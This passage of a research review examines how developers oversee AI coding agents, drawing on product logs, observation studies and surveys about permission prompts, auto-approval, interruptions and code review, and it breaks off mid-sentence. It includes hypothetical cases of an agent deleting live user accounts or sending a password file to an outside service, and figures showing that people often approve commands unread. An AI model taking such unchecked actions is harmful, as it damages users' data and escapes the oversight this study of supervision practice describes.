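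Whatever the exact method, the length of the turns alone would produce much of this pattern. A developer who spends a minute typing a request accounts for 50% of the time if the agent then works for a minute, but only about 1% if it works for 94 minutes. More surprisingly, a person was active for over 30% of the time in 17% of the longest turns. Even in the other 83%, the person could have been watching the whole time without typing.

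Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive, because turns above the 99.9th percentile yielded 0.404 commits each, compared with 0.020 for turns below the 90th. That is a twentyfold difference per turn, but there are 900 times as many of the shorter turns. Out of every 1,000 turns:

- The 900 shortest yield 900 × 0.020 = 18 commits.
- The single longest yields 1 × 0.404 = 0.4 commits.

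The longest turns therefore account for at most about 2% of all commits, and less once the other 99 turns are included. They account for at most about 1.2% of merged pull requests, where the rates are 0.178 and 0.016.

The longest turns also yield fewer commits per hour. They last at least 94 minutes and average 0.404 commits each, or at most 0.26 an hour. The median turn lasts one minute and the 95th percentile is eight minutes, so turns below the 90th percentile can't average much more than four minutes. They yield at least 0.29 commits an hour, and probably several times that. A developer may still prefer a long turn because she can do something else while it runs.

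Commits vary in size, so the share of code from long turns could be larger than 2%. Jellyfish reports that long turns with low supervision added about 11,800 net lines each on average, 11 times as many as long turns with high supervision. But 11,800 lines is more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for an entire chat application in 30 hours. A few turns that added very large automatically generated files could easily account for an average that high.

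### How often people approve actions

In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as trust building steadily, and adds that some people were changing a default that required them to approve every action.

The comparison also involves different kinds of people. It covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who use an agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start, so the chart probably overstates how much an ordinary user changes with experience.

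Newer figures suggest that manual approval had become mostly a formality by the summer. In August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of active terminal users had also written rules that let certain commands run automatically, and Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent to allowing any command. A log could therefore list a session as manual even though the agent rarely had to ask for permission.

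A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe, or that people approved them without reading them. Anthropic tested this with the 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier by replacing one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer with a live database, so real users may reject more of them. Even so, an approval in a log is weak evidence that anyone read the command.

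People pay much more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the requests. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in interruptions. The tool call that Claude Code uses to present a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Some of these may be rejected plans that the log records as interruptions. Either way, developers tended to step in just before the agent began changing code, when a correction takes the least work.

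### Why interruptions rise along with auto-approval

Experienced users interrupt more often even though they approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's February study, people with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approve, interrupting is the main way to stop a mistake in progress.

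This explanation is reasonable, but it can't easily account for the whole increase. Suppose auto-approved turns and other turns each have a fixed interruption rate, and auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of turns. For the overall rate to go from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the rest. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more both with and without auto-approval.

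Experienced users may interrupt more turns partly because their turns contain more actions. If each action has a 0.5% chance of prompting an interruption, a turn of 10 actions has a 4.9% chance of being interrupted and a turn of 19 actions has a 9.1% chance. Experienced users could therefore interrupt nearly twice as many turns without watching the agent any more closely than beginners do. Anthropic takes the rising rate as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input.

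Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, they either had enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. A large minority of interruptions therefore did not involve catching a mistake.

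Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents, since it is often easier to wait for the agent to finish and then say what's wrong. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine tenths of these interventions. The 45.7% is approximate because a model assigned the labels, and in a test on 100 prompts it agreed with human experts 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback. The category also includes cases where developers changed their minds, which isn't the agent's fault.

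### How often the agent asks

The agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain missing passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

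Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it, and they were surprised that this was so far below Anthropic's figure. The two studies probably count different things. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, and Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification uses it. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions that Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic's category is broad enough to include a request for a password. The later models in Baumann and colleagues' data may also ask less, though the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September. Auto mode discourages questions and became the default in August, but because the rate was so stable, that change can't explain most of the difference.

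Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult internal tasks doubled. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. Anthropic's earlier staff study found an average of 4.1 human turns per transcript in August, fewer than the 5.4 interventions reported for the same month, so Anthropic must have defined a session or an intervention differently in the two studies. The decline is believable because both studies found that people stepped in less over time, but interventions per session could also have fallen because people started splitting their work into shorter sessions.

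### Work outside interactive sessions

Like the June study, Anthropic's February turn data leave out non-interactive jobs, where long unattended work is most likely.

The February study also drew on Anthropic's public API, through which customers build their own agents. Anthropic couldn't link API requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude judge each one from its context. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but sometimes counted people who weren't steering the agent, such as the writer of a message the agent was moderating. On the other hand, Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards.

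The 73% also covers work other than coding, since only about half of the calls were for software engineering. Being "involved in some way" is a much weaker condition than approving the action. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

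*AgentLogs* (2026) gathered 635,886 background agent sessions from 363,624 tasks on popular GitHub projects, nearly all of them by Copilot's cloud agent. Tasks averaged about 1.7 sessions, or less than one follow-up, compared with about four turns in a typical interactive Claude Code session. People therefore appear to send background agents fewer messages.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that its results point to a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. One main reason it gives is that the longest turns grew smoothly between October and January instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were gradually using more of the abilities the models already had. The other is that Anthropic's own staff intervened less while getting better results. Anthropic also compares METR's time horizon of nearly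 five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile of turn length, about 42 minutes.

The METR comparison adds very little, because the five hours are how long a person would take to do the task. An agent working at seven times human speed would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, almost exactly the length of those turns. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across them. But its main text concludes that together they suggest models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

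The smooth rise is better evidence, but people switch to a new model gradually, which alone would blur any jump in a chart of all users. Jellyfish separated its turns by model and found something closer to a jump. The 99.9th percentile of turn length for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes, while Opus 4.7 went above 150 minutes during early adoption before settling near 90. The first people to try a new model may save their longest tasks for it, so the model may not have caused the increase.

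A more basic objection is that many turns are short because the agent has reached a decision that only the user can make. A more capable agent still wouldn't know whether a company wants to lock an account after five wrong passwords or ten. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by doing research from questions of preference or intent that the user has to settle. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in the June study people made about 70% of the planning decisions. Some of those choices were technical ones that Claude could have made itself, but the logs don't show how many.

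Developers also work out what they want as they go. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a study by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 Cursor and Copilot sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task in full at the start and instead refined their requests after seeing results. Johnston and colleagues found signs of this in Codex, where the first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for something that would take an experienced person over an hour. A developer who asks an agent to build a whole login page and then to widen a button has given it plenty of latitude, but one of her two turns will be very short.

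People are giving agents bigger tasks than before. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 25.6% of individual Codex users sent at least one request in May 2026 that would take a person more than eight hours, up from 2.1% in December. A model made these estimates from a small sample of users, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes them as directional rather than exact. The rise fits Anthropic's idea that people's use of agents was catching up with what agents could already do. But Codex's models also improved a lot over those months, so the rise doesn't show how much ability was unused at the start.

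The evidence for an overhang is strongest for permissions. Testers who approved commands by hand caught far fewer dangerous ones than the classifier did, so requiring a person to approve each command held the agent back without adding much safety. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive. For decisions about what to build, nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question. Developers would give an agent similar tasks, telling it to ask questions on some and to carry on without asking on others, and then judge whether they got what they wanted.

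## What researchers saw when they watched developers work

Several research groups observed or interviewed experienced developers in 2025 and 2026 and learned some of what product logs leave out. These developers plan the work before the agent starts, give it to the agent in pieces, and check the results. They differ much more in what they do while the agent is working. Some read its reasoning as it appears, some supervise other agents, and at least one watches YouTube. In two of the three observation studies, researchers watched each person code for only 40 to 45 minutes, so they couldn't have seen the long unattended runs that AI companies report.

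### Large plans, small steps

Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers over Zoom for 45 minutes each, then interviewed each for half an hour. The developers had 3 to 25 years of professional experience, with a median of nine. The researchers found 12 of them through their own networks and one through a referral. Participants chose their own tasks and tools, and talked through what they were doing. Five worked on production software, three on exploratory research and development, and five on open-source or personal projects. Six used Cursor and four used Claude Code. Most worked with Claude Sonnet 4, a model much less capable than those of late 2026.

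One researcher measured how much the developers handed over at once by manually counting the steps in their prompts. "Add a login page, lock accounts after five wrong passwords and write a test" would count as three steps.

The 1.8 steps per prompt given earlier is the median of the developers' averages for executed steps. The mean of those averages was about 2.1, and they ranged from 1.0 to 5.0. Six of the developers show how little this figure had to do with the length of a plan:

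| Task | Most steps in one plan or prompt | Most steps executed at once | Average steps per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a web application | 71 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Building a login system | 70 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Building a card game | 11 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Generating a programming interface and its tests | 9 | 13 | 5.0 |
| Improving a prototype for AI safety | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Moving an interface to a new component library | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |

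One developer had the agent execute 13 steps at once, the most of any developer, even though the plan had only nine. This is possible because a prompt can refer to a plan and also ask for extra work.

The step count measures how finely people divide their instructions. That is a reasonable sign of how closely they direct the agent, but a low count doesn't mean that the agent did little. The developer with the lowest average was replacing one library of interface components with another, and an instruction like "replace every button from the old library" is one step even if it changes 200 files. "Rename this variable and delete that comment" is two steps. Only one person estimated the steps, and Huang and colleagues don't report a second count that would show how much the estimates depend on that person's judgement.

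### A prompt that asked for one step out of three

One participant, a developer with ten years' experience, was working on the AI safety prototype in Cursor. He wanted users to be able to score an annotation, a marked piece of text, from 1 to 4. In a prompt of roughly 200 words, he explained that a user would hover over an annotation and press a number key, that the score should appear in a small bubble at the bottom left, and that the system should save the score with everything else. He also told the agent which part of the screen to ignore for now.

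He then listed three steps for the agent: add an optional "quality" field to two named data types, make the application listen for the four keys, and draw the scores on the screen. He named the function to update for the keys and the file where the new code should go. He ended the prompt by telling the agent to take the steps one at a time and "do just step 1 now".

The prompt asked the agent only to add one field to two data types, which an experienced programmer could type in a minute. The rest of the prompt explained what the field would later be used for. If the agent chose a bad way to store the scores, the developer could catch the mistake before the keys and the display depended on it. The prompt already contained nearly all the design decisions.

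He also told the researchers that he had used agents to move a project to React, a common library for building web interfaces, in three days, and that it would have taken him about two weeks alone. He didn't think anyone had found a bug since. The migration, which the 45-minute observation didn't capture, must have involved much more delegated work than the session did, even if he divided it just as finely.

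### Control with and without reading the code

All 13 observed developers kept some control over the implementation. Eleven also directed the design, usually by writing the plan themselves, while the other two were only debugging. Only nine reviewed every change the agent made, and all nine were working in areas they knew well.

Three others had unfamiliar tasks and did not always read the code. They told the agent what to build, let it choose how, and then watched its decisions and tried out the result. Two of them refused to let the agent install additional software packages, and the third used a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it, to find faults in the agent's code. The last of the 13 wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing system worked.

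The title of the study contrasts control with "vibe coding", in which people accept what the AI writes and largely forget about the code. The three developers on unfamiliar tasks were somewhere in between. They would have noticed the agent going in the wrong direction, but not a badly written function that happened to work.

For the survey, Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had recently been active in AI-related projects, including the public pages for Cursor and Claude Code. They received 249 responses and kept 99, after removing people who didn't meet their criteria and five whose answers looked AI-generated. They then grouped the comments by type of task and counted how many people found agents suitable or unsuitable for each. For simple tasks, 33 people found agents suitable and 1 found them unsuitable. The counts were 28 and 2 for following well-defined plans, 3 and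 16 for complex tasks, and 5 and 23 for producing code that needed no changes or checking.

No respondent described agents as suitable for working completely autonomously. One wrote, "I am always reading the output and steering." The survey asked about each person's most recent task with an agent and the kinds of work they preferred to do with or without one. It never asked about full autonomy, so the finding shows only that nobody raised the idea unprompted. That is still informative, because recruitment favoured enthusiasts and 20 respondents said they preferred to use agents for all or most of their work.

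### Four kinds of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The study appeared in June 2026, but the practices it describes are from the same summer as the observations above. The researchers identified four forms of oversight:

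- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of instructions about the project.
- Co-planning means working out the plan with the agent and dividing the task into small pieces. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial few lines of code when the agent couldn't grasp what they wanted.
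- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the result.

The interviewer asked people what they did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four forms partly reflect the questions. More surprisingly, the developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the tasks were small. When an agent finishes in a minute or two, there isn't much to watch, and the developer can just check the result.

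Developers gave other reasons in the interviews. One found that watching and criticising each step took too long, and switched to writing specifications detailed enough for the agent to follow on its own. Another said that an agent that had gone wrong seldom recovered when redirected, so it was better to stop it, improve the prompt and start again.

The developers discussed reviewing more than any other form of oversight, but how thoroughly they did it varied widely. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstration. Reviews could also take longer than expected, because an agent correcting one fault might have changed something elsewhere, and a careful developer had to read everything again after each fix.

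Many developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit". Developers who say they reviewed every line may therefore have inspected the code closely or mostly taken it on trust, depending on how much they know. The nine careful reviewers in the observation study, by contrast, were working within their expertise.

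### Seven stages of supervision

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers work on their own tasks with their usual tools. All had at least three years of professional or graduate research experience. About half used Claude Code and nearly half used Codex, in several cases with add-ons. Each developer worked for up to about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then spent around 30 minutes drawing a diagram of how they supervised the agent.

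From the diagrams and recordings, the researchers derived seven stages:

1. In *plan*, the developer sets the goal, the requirements, the limits and the test for when the work is finished. One participant usually wrote down the situation, the success criteria and things to watch out for.
2. In *monitor*, she reads the agent's reasoning and watches its commands and file changes as they appear. She may send another message without stopping it.
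3. In *wait*, she leaves the agent running and turns to something else.
4. In *review*, she checks the finished work by reading the changed lines, running tests or trying the feature.
5. In *teach*, she sends a follow-up prompt to correct a mistake or supply something she forgot to mention.
6. In *manual fix*, she corrects the code herself, usually because that is quicker than explaining the problem.
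7. In *update assets*, she records what she has learned in a file that the agent will read in later tasks. This stage is optional.

The stages form loops. A developer building a login page might revise the plan three times, leave the agent to work, and discover during review that the page doesn't lock accounts after repeated wrong passwords. If she tells the agent to add this, she goes back to monitoring or waiting before she reviews again. If she adds it herself, she goes straight back to review. If she spots a fundamental mistake while monitoring, she returns to the plan.

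Park and colleagues based their scheme on an older one by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands the machine can execute. A coding agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so writing the plan also instructs the agent. As one participant put it, "the planning itself was the teaching". A prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much thought the developer put into directing the work, because that thought may have gone into a plan they had already revised several times.

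The researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking them to draw their own, which may have influenced the diagrams. But the distinction participants made between waiting and monitoring is one of the study's more convincing findings, because Sheridan's stages don't include waiting.

### What people do while they wait

Participants in Park and colleagues' study used the time spent waiting for the agent differently. One planned and handed over another task. Another did other work or watched YouTube. A third alternated between monitoring and waiting within the same turn, reading the agent's output for a while, doing something else, then coming back and stopping the agent if something seemed badly wrong.

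Many heavy users supervise one agent while they wait for another. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation for an hour each and had them share their screens and walk through a real project. Half were doctoral students on internships. The participants estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time with several AI sessions running at once, 48.6% with a single session and 6.1% without AI. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions at a time. The researchers had asked for people with extensive experience of running sessions in parallel, so these figures describe enthusiasts.

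Participants started extra sessions mainly because they didn't want to sit idle while one agent worked. One developer who ran five or six sessions said it felt like full-time coding again, because they were nearly always answering an agent's question or redirecting an agent. Someone who delegates this way types almost no code but still has very little time away from the screen.

Running several sessions at once also means that nobody watches any one agent closely. Ten of the 14 developers arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, and looked for a stopped spinner or a logo that no longer moved. They still often missed signals, especially errors and requests for clarification, and would return to a session to find it stuck on an unanswered question. An agent that seems to have worked alone for half an hour may therefore have spent most of that time waiting for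 a reply. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the sessions a burden.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans parallel tasks, keeps a record of each session and shows on one screen which agents need attention. In an experiment, 16 developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

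### Forum accounts of runs that lasted days

Developers' online posts describe the longest runs in this research. Park and colleagues collected 41,757 posts from three Reddit forums between May 17 and August 17, 2026. They removed irrelevant posts, used a language model to find passages about supervising agents, and kept the threads with the most such passages. This left 102 threads with 12,912 comments, mostly from forums devoted to Claude Code and Codex.

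In a random sample of 30 of those threads, the researchers marked 1,114 passages by stage:

| Stage | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 366 | 33% |
| Update assets | 230 | 21% |
| Plan | 204 | 18% |
| Teach | 127 | 11% |
| Wait | 74 | 7% |
| Monitor | 73 | 7% |
| Manual fix | 40 | 4% |

People wrote about reviewing agents' work five times as often as they wrote about watching agents work. Reviewing gives people more to argue about than watching does, so this doesn't mean they spent five times as long on it. The sample also can't show how common supervision is, because the researchers chose threads that discussed it heavily.

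One developer reported that, with a well-structured plan, agents could run "for days without interruption" and produce clean, efficient code. Another said that an agent could finish everything in one pass if the architecture and testing plan were tight enough. Similarly, the 42-hour migration described earlier followed a day of specification. Park and colleagues describe this approach as concentrating supervision in the planning stage, and the forum posts contain a lot of detail about what that involves.

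Some developers had the agent interview them about a feature until it stopped asking questions. Others had two models write competing plans, then had each add the best ideas from the other's plan. Before prompting, one developer wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could change, how the software should behave and what the agent must not touch. Another wrote a definition of done, such as a particular test passing with no changes outside a certain file. One developer divided features into smaller pieces than they would have when coding by hand, and found that the results improved.

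The developers also handed some of the supervision to other agents. One set up agents to notice when another agent was stuck and help it. In another arrangement, an adviser agent criticised an implementer agent's work until the adviser had no further criticisms. Some developers used hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at certain moments. One hook ran the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent would find out at once if it had broken something. A relay between Claude and Codex stopped and alerted its owner if anything unusual happened.

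In such accounts, "without interruption" means that no person interrupted the agents, though other agents and automatic checks may have stopped and corrected the work dozens of times. The accounts are believable because long runs are well documented, but nobody inspected the code or confirmed how long the agents had been active. People whose three-day runs went badly also have less reason to recommend their planning method.

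### Time spent watching, by the clock

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, measured how long developers watch an agent. In March 2026, they gave ten developers with at least three years of professional experience up to two hours and 15 minutes to add features to a golf application they had never seen, which had roughly 67,000 lines of code. All ten used GitHub's Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers classified every moment of the screen recordings as one of 14 activities, such as writing a prompt, reading code or monitoring the agent.

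The researchers divided the developers into four groups by how many of the 136 automated tests their code passed and how well they could explain their work afterwards. The tests covered all six tasks, but the developers explained their work on only the first two.

| Group | Developers | Average tests passed | Understanding, out of 14 | Time watching the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed more tests, understood more | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | 24.7% |
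| Passed more tests, understood less | 1 | 112 | 0 | 11.7% |
| Passed fewer tests, understood more | 1 | 31 | 10 | 38.0% |
| Passed fewer tests, understood less | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 11.3% |

Overall, the ten developers spent about 19% of the session watching the agent. They spent much less time reading source code. The group averages for reading ranged from 0.7% to 7.7%, and one person accounted for most of the highest figure. The researchers counted time spent inspecting proposed changes separately, so the low figures don't mean that the developers ignored what the agent wrote.

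The time developers spent watching the agent was more closely related to how well they understood their work than to how many tests they passed. The five developers who could explain their work best spent 27% of their time watching the agent, compared with 11% for the other five. When Qiao and colleagues instead grouped the developers by tests passed, the gap was only 5.5 percentage points, and it almost disappeared when one developer was excluded. With only ten developers, this is weak evidence at most. Watching could improve understanding, but developers who already understand the system could also find the agent's activity more interesting to follow.

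The developer who passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding came closest to full delegation in the observed sessions. This participant asked the agent to check its own work in almost 30% of prompts and admitted to not really having looked at any files. The approach worked as measured by the tests, but the participant would never have to maintain the golf application, and the rules let people move on as soon as a task passed. A developer who had to maintain the code might have read more of it.

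### What changed between 2025 and 2026

| Study | When the work took place | People | What they did while the agent worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | July–August 2025 | 17 interviewed | Rarely watched |
| Huang and colleagues | August–October 2025 | 13 observed | At least five followed the agent's reasoning or decisions |
| Qiao and colleagues | March 2026 | 10 observed | Watched for about 19% of the session |
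| Park and colleagues | Published September 2026 | 19 observed | Alternated between watching and waiting |
| Long and colleagues | Published September 2026 | 14 interviewed | Glanced between sessions, typically three |

Developers' role in planning and review hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. In both years, they decided what the agent should build and judged whether it had succeeded. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compared the 2025 writings of four prominent early adopters with a survey of 171 agent users in August and September 2026. In the survey, 86% still wanted a person to be mainly or entirely responsible for deciding that a change was ready to ship, and 83% said the same about deciding what a task must achieve.

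The job of dividing work into pieces did shift. The early adopters had kept it for themselves, like the developer who asked for "just step 1". By 2026, only 27% of surveyed users thought it should be mainly a person's job, and 43% would leave it mainly or entirely to the agent. The survey asked who should do each task, not who does, and most of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany. Even so, if agents now divide the work themselves, a count of steps per prompt will miss much of what they do. Park and colleagues didn't repeat that count, so we can't tell from their study whether the figure of 1.8 has risen.

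There is little evidence of a trend away from watching agents continuously. The developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already rarely did so in mid-2025, while those in the golf study still watched continuously in March 2026. The studies also measured attention in different ways. Someone in an experiment with one agent and a researcher on the call has little else to do, whereas a developer with three sessions open can't watch them all at once.

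The reason developers look away from their agents seems to have changed. In 2025 they could skip watching because the agent would finish a small task almost at once. In the 2026 studies, some left because the agent could work for a long time without them. In the 2025 survey, 31 of the 99 people already mentioned running several agents, but in 2026 developers described much more elaborate systems for having agents check one another, which would let the developers stay away longer.

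### What a 40-minute session leaves out

Observers can see much more than a log records, but they can't see what a developer is paying attention to. Qiao and colleagues point out that a window may be open while the developer looks elsewhere, and that a developer can read without touching the mouse.

The bigger problem is that the sessions were too short to include even one hour of unattended work. Huang and colleagues' 13 sessions and Park and colleagues' 19 add up to at most about 22 hours of coding, less than the single 30-hour run that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Park and colleagues also asked for tasks with a goal that participants could pursue in about 40 minutes, which ruled out any task that would take an agent all night.

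Very long turns are rare, so they would be hard to observe even in longer sessions. In the product logs, roughly one turn in a thousand lasts most of an hour or longer. The developers in the golf study wrote 380 prompts in total. If their turn lengths had matched those in the logs, the researchers would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one turn that long.

Short sessions also leave out much of the human work. A 40-minute session can't include a day spent on a specification, a colleague's review the next morning, or a fault that customers find a month later. A longer study might therefore find both more autonomy and more supervision, with hours in between when researchers would have nothing to observe.

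Participants needed tasks they could show to strangers, which excluded most confidential company code. This was one reason Huang and colleagues found it difficult to recruit people, and several participants brought personal or open-source projects instead. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. People may be more careful with their employer's payment system than with a card game, but a large company may have the tests and automatic checks that make it safer to leave an agent alone.

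Being observed probably made participants more attentive. In both studies they had to think aloud, and Park and colleagues prompted those who were silent for long. A developer who would normally leave while the agent runs is unlikely to do so during a paid 90-minute session.

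## Approval and code review in surveys and company records

Surveys and company records from 2026 provide some evidence of whether developers supervise agents as closely when nobody is watching, and of what happens to code after they approve it. Researchers can't learn either from observing a developer for 40 minutes. Many developers who read an agent's code carefully still approve some of its commands with little thought. Code review also takes much longer at firms after they adopt coding agents.

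### Reviewing code and approving actions

Developers can check the code an agent writes, the actions it takes while writing it, or both. Suppose the agent building the login page asks to run a script that deletes all user accounts, so that it can test the page on an empty table. If the developer approves and the script is connected to the live database, her customers lose their accounts, but the diff still shows a working login page. An agent could also read a file of passwords and send them to an outside service without changing any code.

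Developers review code after the work is done, and they can spend an hour on it or come back to it the next day. Approval requests come in the middle of a task, when developers have to predict what a command will do. Because these are separate checks, the high rates of auto-approval in product logs are compatible with careful code review.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about approval and code review. They recruited participants over five weeks in August and September 2026, first through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each valid response earned $6, which also attracts people who rush through surveys. In five submissions, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model.

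The researchers kept about a third of the 583 submissions. They removed 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks and duplicate answers, and another 251 for finishing too quickly. Pilot testers had taken a median of 24 minutes, and the cut-off for the LinkedIn group was 13 minutes. The researchers then read 38 suspicious responses and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

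Such heavy screening probably removed some fast but honest people, but the time limit removed nobody from the Prolific group, whose main results pointed in the same direction. The sample isn't representative of all developers. Nearly a third were freelance or independent, and the largest group had three to five years of programming experience, compared with a median of nine years among the developers Huang and colleagues observed. Half used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

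### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Fifty-two percent of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Wu and colleagues also asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading secret files and changing the settings of live systems.

| Code review habit | Often approved at least one type of action without close review | Did not |
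|---|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all code (105 people) | 64 (61%) | 41 (39%) |
| Reviewed less (97 people) | 65 (67%) | 32 (33%) |

The difference between the two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Only 41 of the 202 people, about a fifth, were careful in both ways.

The 61% sounds worse than it is, because approving just one of the seven types without close review was enough to count. For any single type, only a minority did this often, from 21% for reading secret or sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and other outside tools. If these habits were unrelated, at least 81% of people would have had one or more of them, but the actual figure for the whole sample was 64%. The habits therefore tend to occur in the same people, and about a third of respondents had none.

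Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They didn't ask about rules that let certain commands run automatically, and someone who had written many such rules might see only the riskier requests.

Among respondents aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those aware of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

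Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with closer approval or more safeguards. Those who read diffs were an exception, since they were more careful about four of the seven types, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another reason may be that reading diffs is a specific practice, whereas respondents can take "carefully reviewed" to mean almost anything.

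These survey answers qualify the observation studies' finding that developers control agents carefully. Most of Huang and colleagues' 13 developers reviewed every change, but a developer can do that and still barely glance at the commands. In Anthropic's test, people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which suggests that they do approve commands with little scrutiny, as developers report in surveys.

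In the same survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, so the answers don't suggest hands-off use either. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changing more than requested (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. These developers pay much more attention to whether they are getting what they asked for than to how the agent does it, and only 20% kept or checked a record of its actions.

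### Why developers grant different amounts of autonomy

Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Among those who rated each activity, 53% gave a 4 or 5 to testing, 51% to documentation, 39% to security and compliance, and 34% to planning. Ratings varied widely for every activity. For example, 12% supervised agents closely in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning.

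To compare the influence of the person and the activity, Wu and colleagues used a model that splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

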